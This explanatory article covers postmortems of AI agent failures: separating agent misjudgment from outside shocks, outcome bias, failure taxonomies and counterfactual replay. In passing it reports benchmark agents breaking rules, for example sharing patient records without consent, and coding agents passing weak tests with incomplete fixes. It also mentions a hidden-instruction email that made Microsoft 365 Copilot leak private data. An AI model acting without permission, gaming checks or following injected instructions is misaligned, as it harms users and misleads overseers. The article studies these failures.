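# Separating an AI agent's misjudgment from unforeseeable shocks in failure analysis

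## What does a postmortem of an AI agent have to decide?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Most of today's agents run on a large language model. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. This loop can continue for dozens or hundreds of steps (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The full record of what the agent received and did during one run is called its trajectory.

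When a run ends badly, the people responsible for it may investigate and write a postmortem, which explains what happened, why, and what should change. Software companies wrote postmortems long before they had agents. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large online services, describes a postmortem as a record of the incident and its impact, the actions people took to limit the damage, the root causes, and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat.

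Root causes are harder to find in an agent than in a conventional program. A conventional program often stops with an error message close to the point where it went wrong, but an agent can carry on with no visible fault. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may only become apparent at step 50. An agent also makes choices under uncertainty, in an environment that changes independently of it, so its failures can come from a poor choice, bad luck or both. Investigators have to decide how much each contributed.

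A misjudgment is a decision that was poor given the information the agent had or should have obtained. An exogenous shock is an event that affects the outcome but whose occurrence the agent did not influence, such as a network failure or a road closure. A single failure can involve both a misjudgment and a shock.

Whether a decision was a misjudgment depends on the agent's information set, which is everything in its input or memory when it decided, plus anything it could have found out at that point with reasonable effort. The trajectory shows what the agent saw, but often not what it could have looked up. An investigator also needs records of the tools to determine that, which is one reason *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks developers to keep each tool's documentation, errors and state alongside the agent's own logs.

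Researchers can easily separate an agent's misjudgment from an outside shock when they create the shock themselves. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) ran agents on a task once undisturbed and then again with a deliberate fault, such as a tool that stopped responding or returned corrupted output. The undisturbed run shows that the fault came from the environment, not the model. Investigators of a real incident rarely have an undisturbed run for comparison. Even with one, they would know only where the fault came from, and would still have to decide whether the agent should have prepared for it.

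### A migration without a copy

Suppose an agent has to migrate a database, moving its contents from one storage system to another. Making a copy first costs 2 units of money or staff time. A storage outage strikes 1% of migrations whatever the agent does. The outage costs a further 20 units if a copy exists, because someone has to restore it, and 1,000 if there is none, because the data are gone. The agent had all these figures when it skipped the copy, and the outage struck.

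The usual way to compare the two options is by expected value, the average result over many repetitions. To find it, multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products:

- with a copy: 2 + (0.01 × 20) = 2.2
- without a copy: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Copying is better on average by 7.8 units per migration, a result that does not depend on the outage having happened. It remains better at any outage rate above about 1 in 490, so the agent did not need a precise estimate of that rate.

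Language models choose partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may copy today and skip tomorrow. An agent's policy is how likely it is to take each action in each situation. An agent that copies in 70% of migrations and skips in 30% has an expected cost of (0.7 × 2.2) + (0.3 × 10), or 4.54. A postmortem starts from one action in one run, but a lasting remedy has to change the policy, or change the system around the agent so that the policy does less harm.

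Blaming the outage alone leaves out the agent's decision to skip the copy. The migration would have caused no loss without the outage, but a copy would have limited the loss to 22, and a 1% outage rate is an ordinary condition of the job. A team that blames only the outage will complain to the storage provider, and the agent will go on skipping copies.

"The agent did it" is also true, since a copy would have saved 978 of the 1,000 units lost. But the agent had no influence on the outage, and a careful agent would still have lost 22 units that day. Skipping the copy leads to no loss 99 times in 100. A reader who hears only this verdict may mistake a choice that is worse by 7.8 units on average for a 1,000-unit error.

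### Good decisions with bad outcomes, and the reverse

Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote Ward Edwards's view that every real decision is a bet and should be judged by the stakes and the odds. They add that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Such information can still be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, when nobody has a record of that. People find this rule hard to follow, and the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out is called outcome bias.

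Good and bad decisions can each have good or bad outcomes, which gives four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto names them in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), and the database example illustrates each one below.

| | No outage (99%) | Outage (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent copied first | Deserved win: cost 2 | Bad beat: cost 22 |
| Agent skipped the copy | Dumb luck: cost 0 | Just deserts: cost 1,000 |

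The run under investigation sits in the bottom right. Otto's name for that cell is a little harsh, since the agent decided badly but was also unlucky. The cell beside it, dumb luck, is more troublesome. It has the lowest cost in the table, so anyone who ranks runs by cost will put the reckless ones first. Otto considers this combination the most damaging of the four because the reward comes before anyone notices the flaw in the process.

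A log of failures cannot correct this. Out of 1,000 migrations without a copy, about 10 will meet an outage and enter the log. The other 990 will finish without losing data. Since only an outage destroys data in this example, every entry will contain one, and blaming the outage will seem right every time to someone who reads only the log. Most of the evidence about the agent's policy is in the 990 runs that nobody reviewed. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, made the related argument that organisations fail to learn from near-misses because managers count them as successes and then feel safer.

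Recent tests suggest that AI agents often reach the right outcome through a faulty process. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, and checked whether the agent had permission and supporting evidence for each action when it took it. Across 1,974 runs by fourteen models, the agent reached every required outcome in 921, but broke a procedural rule on the way in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs it lacked a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this pattern "corrupt success" and reports it in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks.

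These figures need some care because breaking a rule is not quite the same as taking a bad risk. Sharing a patient's records without consent is wrong even if nothing further comes of it, whereas running the migration without a copy is wrong only because of what might follow. Coding agents offer a closer parallel to the migration. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies some of their successful runs as "lucky passes", which make up 0.5% to 23.2% of successes depending on the model. In one common kind, the agent writes a partial fix that passes because the available tests are too weak to expose the missing case, so the problem stays hidden until that case comes up.

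### Three senses of "unforeseeable"

People often defend a failed decision by saying that the event that upset it was unforeseeable. The word covers at least three situations, each with a different bearing on how to judge the agent's decision.

In the database example, nobody could have predicted the day of the outage, but its frequency was known. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report on risk in the offshore industry, calls such events "perfect storms". Experts understand the weather systems involved and can calculate how often waves of a given height will occur, and engineers design platforms accordingly. Unpredictable timing does not excuse an agent for ignoring a known rate, because the agent can still weigh the expected loss, 1% of 1,000, against the price of a copy.

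The agent may also have missed an event it could have learned about. In a variant of the example, the agent has no outage figures, but the storage provider's status page carries a warning about that afternoon. The outage then surprises the agent but not the provider. The Norwegian report calls such events "unknown knowns", known to some people and unknown to others. Whether the agent misjudged depends on how much effort it would have taken to find the warning. If one query would have revealed it, the warning belonged to the information set, and the agent's surprise is itself a sign of misjudgment.

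Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveGeo*, show how an investigator can test for this. They placed agents in simulated versions of six real cities and asked them to plan trips and choose places while traffic, opening hours and users' requirements changed on a fixed schedule. For every failed run, they kept separate records of the agent's behaviour and of the world, which let them distinguish what the agent had observed, what it could have queried at the time, and what was available only in retrospect. One language model then proposed causes for the failure, and a second checked them against the records. In the changing cities, 79.4% of the failures they attributed occurred mainly because the agent missed updates it could have accessed. That share should not be applied to real incidents, because the benchmark contains no unknowable events. Its designers made sure that agents could discover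 every relevant change through their tools.

Finally, an event may be something nobody's model included. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian report, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Their experiments supported this, but had used too little gas. For a database, the equivalent would be data loss through a mechanism that no engineer had described. The agent could not have discovered it with any query, so failing to predict it is not a misjudgment. But it may still have been a misjudgment not to copy the data first, because a copy protects against many kinds of data loss, including some that nobody has thought of.

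People often call an event unforeseeable when it was known but someone judged its probability negligible. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, counts this as a separate type of surprise. In a postmortem, it is better to treat the judgment as an estimate, which can be sound or poor. If the agent's written reasoning reads "outages are rare, so no copy is needed", then the agent did consider the outage and gave it too little weight. Even a 1% chance of an outage is nearly five times the probability at which making a copy becomes worthwhile.

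Whenever an event is called unthinkable, the question in the Norwegian report is "unthinkable for whom?" A postmortem that calls an event "unforeseeable" should name the person or system that could not have foreseen it, and the moment when foresight would have mattered.

### When a poor response follows a shock

The example so far has one decision followed by one shock, but real trajectories continue after the shock. Suppose the outage lasts ten minutes and leaves most of the records recoverable on the old disk. The agent sees the error, restarts the migration from the beginning and overwrites those records. The outage was exogenous, but the restart caused much of the final loss.

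The postmortem has to judge each decision separately, based on the information the agent had at the time, because a single label for the whole run would hide the differences between decisions. Before the migration, the agent faced a 1% chance of an outage. By the restart, the outage had already happened, and the agent had an error message confirming it. A reviewer could excuse the agent for not making a copy, for example if it lacked the figures, and still fault the restart. An agent could also be at fault for skipping the copy but then handle the emergency as well as anyone could.

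Mixed cases of this sort are common in the *LiveGeo* results. Zhou and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent had observed every change that mattered to its task. When the only changes in the city were those that belonged to the task, 43.1% of these runs ended in a correct final decision. In 36.4%, the agent reported the changes accurately but still decided wrongly. Some of those errors may have had little to do with the changes, since the tasks were hard for every model even when nothing in the city changed. But they show that an agent can know about a shock and still fail to act on it.

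*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) uses the category "environment disturbance" for server instability, unexpected pop-ups and changes in a database's structure, any of which can ruin a run even when the agent's reasoning and actions were locally correct. But it also describes long-running agents as especially vulnerable unless they are designed to check the environment again and to recover, for example by retrying or waiting. On that view, "environment fault" fairly describes how the trouble began but leaves open whether a better agent would have got through.

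### Who uses the answer

A postmortem usually ends with a failure label, a short statement of the cause such as "agent error" or "environment fault". Several groups then use the label for different purposes.

Engineers want to stop the failure from happening again. Google's guide recommends "blameless" postmortems, in which they assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had and investigate why that information was incomplete. It argues partly that one can fix systems but not people. That argument applies less well to agents, because developers can change them. Still, the easiest fix in the database case may be a migration tool that won't start without a copy, which engineers can install without deciding how much of the loss to attribute to the agent.

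Trainers need to know only whether the policy should change, since the label may become a reward, a penalty or a written lesson that shapes later runs. An insurer that covers thousands of migrations cares mostly about the averages, which are 10 units per migration for agents that skip the copy and 2.2 for agents that make one. It can price the difference, or require copies, without assigning blame for any one outage. A court has to decide who bears a single loss of 1,000 units.

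American transport law separates two of these purposes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and litigants cannot use any part of its reports on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages from that accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that it had used only the report's factual findings. The court struck the report anyway, holding that the ban covers the document containing the board's conclusion about probable cause.

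## How do investigators sort the causes of a failure?

Engineers have several methods for tracing the causes of an accident. The methods differ in how many causes an investigator records and where they put an outside event, such as the storage outage in the database example.

### Chains and trees

The simplest method is the five whys, which Taiichi Ohno taught at the carmaker Toyota. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why again about each answer until he or she reaches a cause worth fixing. In Ohno's example, a machine stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The overload came from a dry bearing, the bearing was dry because the oil pump drew too little oil, and the pump was weak because metal scraps had worn its shaft. The scraps had got in because there was no strainer. Adding a strainer would keep the failure from recurring, while replacing the fuse would only have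 restarted the machine for a while.

In the database case, the first question already has two true answers. The data vanished because the storage went down, and because no second copy existed. An investigator who follows the outage soon arrives at the provider's hardware and records an outside event as the root cause. One who follows the missing copy might get these answers:

1. Why was there no copy? The agent skipped it.
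2. Why did the agent skip it? Its instructions asked for a cheap, quick migration and did not mention copies.
3. Why did the instructions leave copies out? The team adapted them from a manual for engineers, who made copies out of habit.
4. Why did nobody notice the gap? Earlier migrations without a copy had ended well, and the team reviewed only failures.

Both chains are accurate. The method has no rule for choosing between them, so the outage may be the root cause in one report and go unmentioned in another.

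A fault tree shows how errors and outside events could lead to a loss, alone or together. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the loss at the top and asks which events could directly produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. The analyst repeats the question for each event until reaching events whose probabilities are known. Outside events appear at the bottom of the tree, next to broken parts and human errors.

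For the database, permanent loss requires an outage AND the lack of a usable copy. There is no usable copy if the agent skips copying OR if the copy turns out to be unreadable. Take the agent that copies in 70% of migrations, and suppose that 1 copy in 100 is unreadable:

- no usable copy: 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.01) = 0.307
- permanent loss: 0.01 × 0.307 = 0.00307, or about 3 in 1,000 migrations

The tree makes it easy to compare remedies. If the agent always copied, the risk would fall to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Halving the outage rate would leave it at about 1.5 in 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if outages and skipped copies are independent. If the agent tends to skip the copy when storage is slow, and slow storage often precedes an outage, the true risk is higher. The tree also doesn't show whether skipping the copy was reasonable, because it treats both the agent's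 choice and the outage simply as events with probabilities.

### Layers and controls

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up and a hazard passes through them all. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers left behind, perhaps years earlier. An outside event is usually either the hazard itself or a local trigger that opens another hole. In the database case, the slices might be the agent's instructions, a migration tool that could require a copy, and a reviewer who could reject the plan. The outage determined when the loss happened, but the loss also required holes in all of these defences.

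The picture fits passive defences better than defences that act. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software incidents, considers a proposal to put agents on call to repair online services. Hochstein expects that agents will one day meet a fault they cannot handle, try to fix it anyway, and make it worse before any human gets involved. The protective layer itself then adds to the damage, as it did when the database agent restarted the migration and overwrote recoverable records.

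Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), has five parts. Investigators first define the system's boundary, the loss and the hazards, and describe the events without assigning blame. They then map who or what controlled each part of the system and what feedback each controller received. For every controller, they ask why its actions seemed right given what it knew. They then check the whole control structure for problems such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed. Finally, they recommend improvements.

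Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when combined with the worst environmental conditions. In the database case, the outage is the environmental condition, and the hazard is running a migration with only one copy of the data. That hazard was present in every migration without a second copy, including the 990 in 1,000 in which no outage occurred. An investigator using CAST could therefore find the problem before any data was lost.

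CAST can also explain a loss in which nothing broke. Suppose the agent minimised cost as instructed, the migration tool deleted each old record after moving it, as its designers intended, and the provider kept outages to the 1% it had promised. The data were lost even though every part did its job. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

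### Trigger, root cause and luck

Google's guide to running online services includes a sample postmortem with separate headings for the root causes and the trigger. In its invented example, the discovery of a new sonnet leads crowds of users of a Shakespeare search service to search for a word that appears in none of the known works. Each failed search leaks a little of the server's capacity, and under the heavy traffic the servers crash. The trigger is the sudden rise in traffic, which exposes an existing bug. The service's engineers could have fixed the leak, even though they could not have prevented the discovery.

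A third heading, "Where we got lucky", is for unplanned help. In the sample, a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts happened to have a copy of the new sonnet. These entries show readers that the same failure could do more damage next time.

In a postmortem of the lost database, the outage would be the trigger, and the root causes would include the skipped copy and the tool that allowed it. If an analyst had happened to export the most valuable table that morning, that would be listed as good luck, but the template has no heading for bad luck. An outage that hits 1% of migrations and one that hits one in a million both appear as "trigger" unless the writer adds the rate. Triggers and root causes can also overlap, and in Google's sample the heavy traffic appears under both.

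Critics object that a root cause is only the point where the investigator stopped asking why. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause with a known cure. A team may stop at the agent because it can rewrite the agent's instructions, or at the outage because its storage contract pays compensation.

Advocates of systems approaches respond by looking for all the conditions that contributed to a failure instead of a single root cause. This only partly meets the objection, since an investigator using CAST still has to decide where the system ends. A long list of conditions can also hide which ones mattered most. But the same report can cover both the outage and the skipped copy, with a remedy for each.

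### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

Ezell and colleagues adapt the systems approach to AI agents and sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use.
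- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They lie closest to the incident, but they arise from the other factors.

Contextual factors include outside shocks, but also many other things. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that sometimes offers generic advice because a rate limit (a cap on requests) stops it from reading the customer's order history. Ambiguous requests and tools with more access than the task needs are also contextual factors, but they are choices that somebody made. An investigator who treated all contextual factors as bad luck would excuse those choices.

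To test these explanations, the investigator needs activity logs and system documentation as well as tool records. The logs should contain the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. The documentation should identify the exact version of the agent and what recently changed. In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, the model's reasoning helps to test for all three groups of causes, whereas tool errors and states help only with contextual factors. A team that keeps the transcript but not the tool records will therefore find it easier to detect the agent's mistakes than faults in the environment.

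Missing records can also prevent investigators from determining what kind of mistake the agent made. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public record does not show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two possibilities call for different remedies. The assistant's written reasoning might show which one occurred, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

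### Failure taxonomies and the environment

Investigators who review many runs usually assign each failure to a category from a fixed list, called a taxonomy. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on teams of agents, describes several taxonomies that sort failures by where they arise in the agent's workflow, such as planning, execution or response. Outside events do not fit easily into such a list, and only some taxonomies have a category for them.

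*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they could find in software and web-research runs. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how single agents interact with their environment in *Aegis*. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled every failure in each run and then identified the critical one, the earliest from which the agent never recovered.

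| Taxonomy | Date | Sample | Category for an outside fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, Cemri and colleagues | March 2025, revised October 2025 | 1,642 runs | None | System design 44.2%, misalignment between agents 32.3%, verification 23.5% |
| TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues | May 2025 | 148 runs, 841 errors | "System Execution Errors" | "Rare", no total given |
| Aegis, Song and colleagues | August 2025 | 142 failed runs | None for a tool outage | None |
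| AgentRx, Barke and colleagues | February 2026, later revised | 170 failed runs | "System Failure" | 0% to 14.3% of critical failures, depending on the setting |

MAST sorts every failure in its sample into three groups, so a run that failed because a tool stopped responding would have to go into one of them or stay unlabelled. TRAIL has codes for rate limits, refused logins and failing services. Deshpande and colleagues warn that such errors are uncommon but can be catastrophic because agents struggle to recover from them. But the same group includes timeouts from endless loops, which an agent can cause itself. The share of each error type also depends on how the researchers set up the runs. For the software tasks, they added limits on output length and other constraints to provoke errors, and 42% of all the errors they found concerned formatting or failure to follow instructions.

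In AgentRx, the share of failures caused by the environment depends heavily on how "environment" is defined. "System Failure" means that the agent could not connect to a tool, and the published percentages work out to 8 of the 170 runs, or about 5%. Six of the eight come from an agent that diagnosed incidents in real cloud services, where connections do fail. Three other categories also describe obstacles outside the agent's reasoning: blocks by safety rules or access restrictions, requests that lacked necessary information, and requests for which no tool existed. Including them raises the total to 45 runs, or 26%, though an agent could have coped with some of these obstacles, for instance by asking the user for the missing information.

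Barke and colleagues also allow only one category per critical step. Their annotators applied the rules consistently, and three people who independently labelled 30 runs reached an average kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But even a label that all three agree on can be incomplete, because if a tool returns an error and the agent misreads it, the annotator has to choose between the tool's error and the agent's misreading.

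The customer-service company Sierra offers a simpler scheme in the code for *tau-bench*, its 2024 test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. A program uses a language model to assign each failure to the user, the agent or the environment. These are the right parties for a postmortem to consider, but Sierra warns that the model may assign failures wrongly. The program then names the type of fault, and all four types describe something the agent did or failed to do, such as using the wrong tool.

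Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Reading a finished transcript cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. MAST's verification failures, for instance, are also frequent in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a causal claim needs a replay in which only the suspected cause changes.

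They also show that a benchmark's design can make one cause's share of failures large. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share is not evidence of a special weakness. Design affects the share of environment faults too, since a benchmark whose simulated tools never break will contain no outages, even if agents encounter them in real use.

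### How much the environment changes results

A more direct approach is to keep the agent the same, change its surroundings and measure the difference. Song and colleagues did this after building their taxonomy. In one medical task, a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often carried on as if they had the full records. The taxonomy classes this as the agent's failure to find the data. But the researchers could address it by having the tool state how many records existed and how many it had returned.

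Across five benchmarks, changes of this kind raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% with no change to the agents, so an "agent error" label does not mean that the agent is the best thing to fix. The average gain was 11.8% on the tasks the researchers had studied when designing the changes and 7.0% on new ones, so the smaller figure is the better guide to other work. The changes also exposed new problems. With GPT-4.1 on the medical tasks the researchers had studied, failures to find data fell from ten to none, but four runs now exhausted their budget because the agent was reading so much more.

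Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's earlier fixes affect its later ones in *ChainSWE*. They tested seven models on 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when the agent started each bug with correct versions of all the earlier fixes. It fell to 36.5% when the agent started with the code its own earlier fixes had left, and with no memory of having made them.

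Almost all the damage appeared after the first bug in a chain. GPT-5.5 solved about the same share of first bugs in both conditions, but it solved 75.9% of third bugs when it started from the correct version and 28.2% when it started from its own earlier work. So the later bugs were not harder in themselves. Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs and found that in 318 of them (48%), the agent had solved the same bug from the correct version. Some of those may be due to chance, since an agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting point, but chance cannot explain the steep drop along the chain.

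An investigator who looked only at the third bug might blame the environment, since the code was already damaged when the agent started on it. But the same agent had caused that damage earlier in the chain, usually by leaving a fix incomplete, so it was not an external shock. Investigators have to choose how far back to look before they can decide which causes are external.

Some failures are caused by errors in the test itself. On its *Benchmark* page for the airline half of tau-bench, Princeton HAL reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The top score on that page is 58.4%, compared with 83.1% on a second page that covers only the other 26 tasks. The gap does not exactly measure the effect of the faulty tasks, because the two scores may belong to different agents. Still, failure on a faulty task is weak evidence of misjudgment.

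Faulty tasks can also distort a taxonomy of failures. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the original release had 50 airline tasks, and the maintainers issued corrected sets in March 2026. Song and colleagues sampled 50 airline tasks in 2025, so they probably included the faulty ones. They found that the most common airline failure was breaking the airline's rules, but some of those cases may reflect contradictions in the rules.

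### When researchers cause the fault themselves

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by injecting faults, as in the disturbed runs of *When Agentic Executions Fail*. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs, inserted an error of a chosen type, and made sure the task then failed. They therefore know which step and type of error caused each failure, and can check whether a diagnostic tool identifies both. Their ten types include "Execution Failure", for tools and services that break while in use. Because the collection includes only faults that made the task fail, it cannot show how often agents recover from such faults.

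A fault can alter a run without altering its outcome if the program choosing the actions recovers from it. In a small experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a task at 24 points and continued from each one several times, while tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. At the 20% rate, continuations from the same point differed at 22 of the 24 points, yet the final grade never changed because the program retried after a failure. That program followed a known correct solution and used no language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well real agents recover.

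Developers rarely test agents for resilience. Huo and colleagues report that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and that most of those tests concern security.

Knowing that a fault was injected doesn't settle whether the agent should have coped with it. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, and each call fails independently 5% of the time. An agent that gives up at the first error will fail in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of its runs. An agent that retries each failed call once loses a call only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so it fails in about 2.5% of runs. For both agents, a tool fault is a but-for cause of every failure, meaning that the run would have succeeded without it. But the first agent could have avoided most of its failures by retrying each failed call once.

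Other faults give the agent less evidence that something is wrong. A tool may return a plausible but wrong number with no error message, and a retry may produce the same number again. Whether the agent should have noticed depends on what else it could have checked and how much effort that would have taken. Retrying can also be a mistake. If a payment service accepts a payment but its confirmation never arrives, a second attempt may charge the customer twice. In both cases, the investigator has to ask what a competent agent would have done with the same information.

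## Would the failure have happened if the agent had acted differently?

An event is a but-for cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. To test for this, an investigator imagines the same run with the event removed or replaced and asks whether the failure still occurs. In the database example, the outage and the skipped copy are both but-for causes. If the agent had made a copy before the outage, the cost would have been 22 units instead of 1,000. Without the outage, skipping the copy would have cost nothing.

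The test therefore cannot divide the blame between the two causes without a further rule. The two reductions, 978 and 1,000, add up to almost twice the loss because each one includes all the loss that the causes produced together. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same problem for pairs of agent errors. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, each step looks fully responsible.

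The but-for test shows only that a decision made a difference, so it also picks out causes that nobody would call mistakes. Suppose the agent began the migration at two o'clock and the outage started at ten past. The data would have survived if the agent had begun at four, so the starting time is a but-for cause too. But nothing the agent knew made two o'clock riskier than four, whereas copying was the better choice on the figures it had.

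The answer also depends on which alternative action the investigator has in mind. The agent might have copied everything, copied only the most valuable table, or asked a person first. Each would have led to a different loss, so a but-for claim should name the alternative.

### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test fails when two events would each have caused the failure alone. Suppose the agent mistakenly deletes the only copy of the data at the moment the outage destroys the disk. Preventing just one of these events would not have saved the data, so the test wrongly concludes that neither caused the loss.

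The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a fix in 2005. They describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, and let the investigator hold some variables at chosen values while changing the suspected cause. If the investigator supposes the outage didn't happen, whether the data is lost depends on the deletion, so the deletion counts as a cause. The same reasoning makes the outage a cause. Further conditions limit what the investigator may suppose, so that not every event qualifies. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values, and the two events together form one cause.

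Now suppose the agent deletes the data at two o'clock and the outage hits the now-empty disk at ten past. Under the but-for test, the deletion is still not a cause, because the outage would have destroyed the data anyway. On the Halpern–Pearl account, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the outage destroyed nothing. With that fixed, the data would survive if the agent didn't delete them, so the deletion is a cause and the outage is not. The investigator needs accurate timestamps to tell this case from the previous one.

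### Keeping the outage or drawing it again

An investigator who has a working copy of the agent and its environment can run the alternative instead of imagining it. This is called a replay. The investigator first has to decide what to do about chance, because a replay can either keep the outage or let chance decide again whether one occurs. For the agent that copies in 70% of migrations, and assuming every copy is readable, the possibilities are:

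| Kept from the original run | Drawn again | Chance of losing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Outage and skipped copy | Nothing | 100% |
| Outage | Agent's choice | 30% |
| Skipped copy | Outage | 1% |
| Neither | Both | 0.3% |

The second row shows how likely this agent was to lose the data, given that an outage was coming. The third row shows how risky it was to skip the copy, and the fourth shows how often the agent loses data in ordinary work. The investigator has to hold the outage fixed and force the agent to copy the data to find out whether a copy would have saved it that day.

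Investigators can misread replays whether they redraw the outage at random or keep it fixed. Suppose an investigator adds a copy of the data, redraws the outage, and sees the data survive. This is weak evidence that the copy helped, because the data would also survive in 99 of 100 replays without one. It would take about 300 such replays to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. An investigator who instead keeps the outage in every replay may wrongly conclude that skipping a copy is nearly always disastrous.

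Keeping the outage in every replay is justified only if the agent did not influence it. If the agent's own traffic overloaded the storage, keeping the outage will hide the agent's part in causing it.

### The decisive error

Researchers who study agent failures mostly use a narrower form of the but-for test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with a benchmark called Who&When, for systems in which several agents share a task. For each step, they ask whether the task would have succeeded if the agent acting there had taken a correct action instead. If so, the agent and the step form a candidate pair. The decisive error is the candidate with the earliest step.

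Only an agent's step can count as the decisive error, so an outside event never can, however improbable it was. This does little harm in the case of the lost database, where the decisive error was skipping the copy. But suppose the agent had made a copy, and two unrelated faults destroyed both versions. A search for the decisive error would then find nothing, or it would settle on a step that was wrong only in hindsight, such as starting at two o'clock. Under this definition, an action is "correct" if it would have led to success, whether or not the agent had any reason to take it.

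The format of the records can also hide outside events. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) stores each tool's output inside the step of the agent that called the tool, and its method attributes the failure to the agent whose step it selects. If a tool returns a false figure and the method selects that step, the agent is blamed for the tool's error.

Other researchers define the target differently. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. This covers runs with two errors that would each have caused the failure, where correcting only one doesn't help, although the paper's tests concentrate on single steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent whose job is to check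 facts lets it through, the paper holds the checker responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then.

These definitions can give different answers for the same run. After the agent skips the copy, 99% of continuations still succeed, so failure becomes inevitable only when the outage happens ten minutes later. The decisive error is the skipped copy, but under Chen and colleagues' definition, whichever component was acting at the time of the outage is responsible.

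### How often language models find the right step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs with human labels. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of them, which average about 9 steps, and a hand-designed system produced the other 58, which average about 52. In the first tests, in 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave language models the transcript all at once, step by step, or in halves. The best method for identifying the agent responsible for the failure was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step responsible was right in 14.2%.

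Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs and planting faults. Rafi and colleagues have a language model work out how the task should have gone, trace which steps depend on which, and judge whether correcting a suspect step would have rescued the run. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) address a common source of error, that later steps often look worse than the original mistake. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. Their method uses a model's internal attention to estimate how far each step relies on earlier ones, then uses those estimates to pass suspicion back to the earlier steps.

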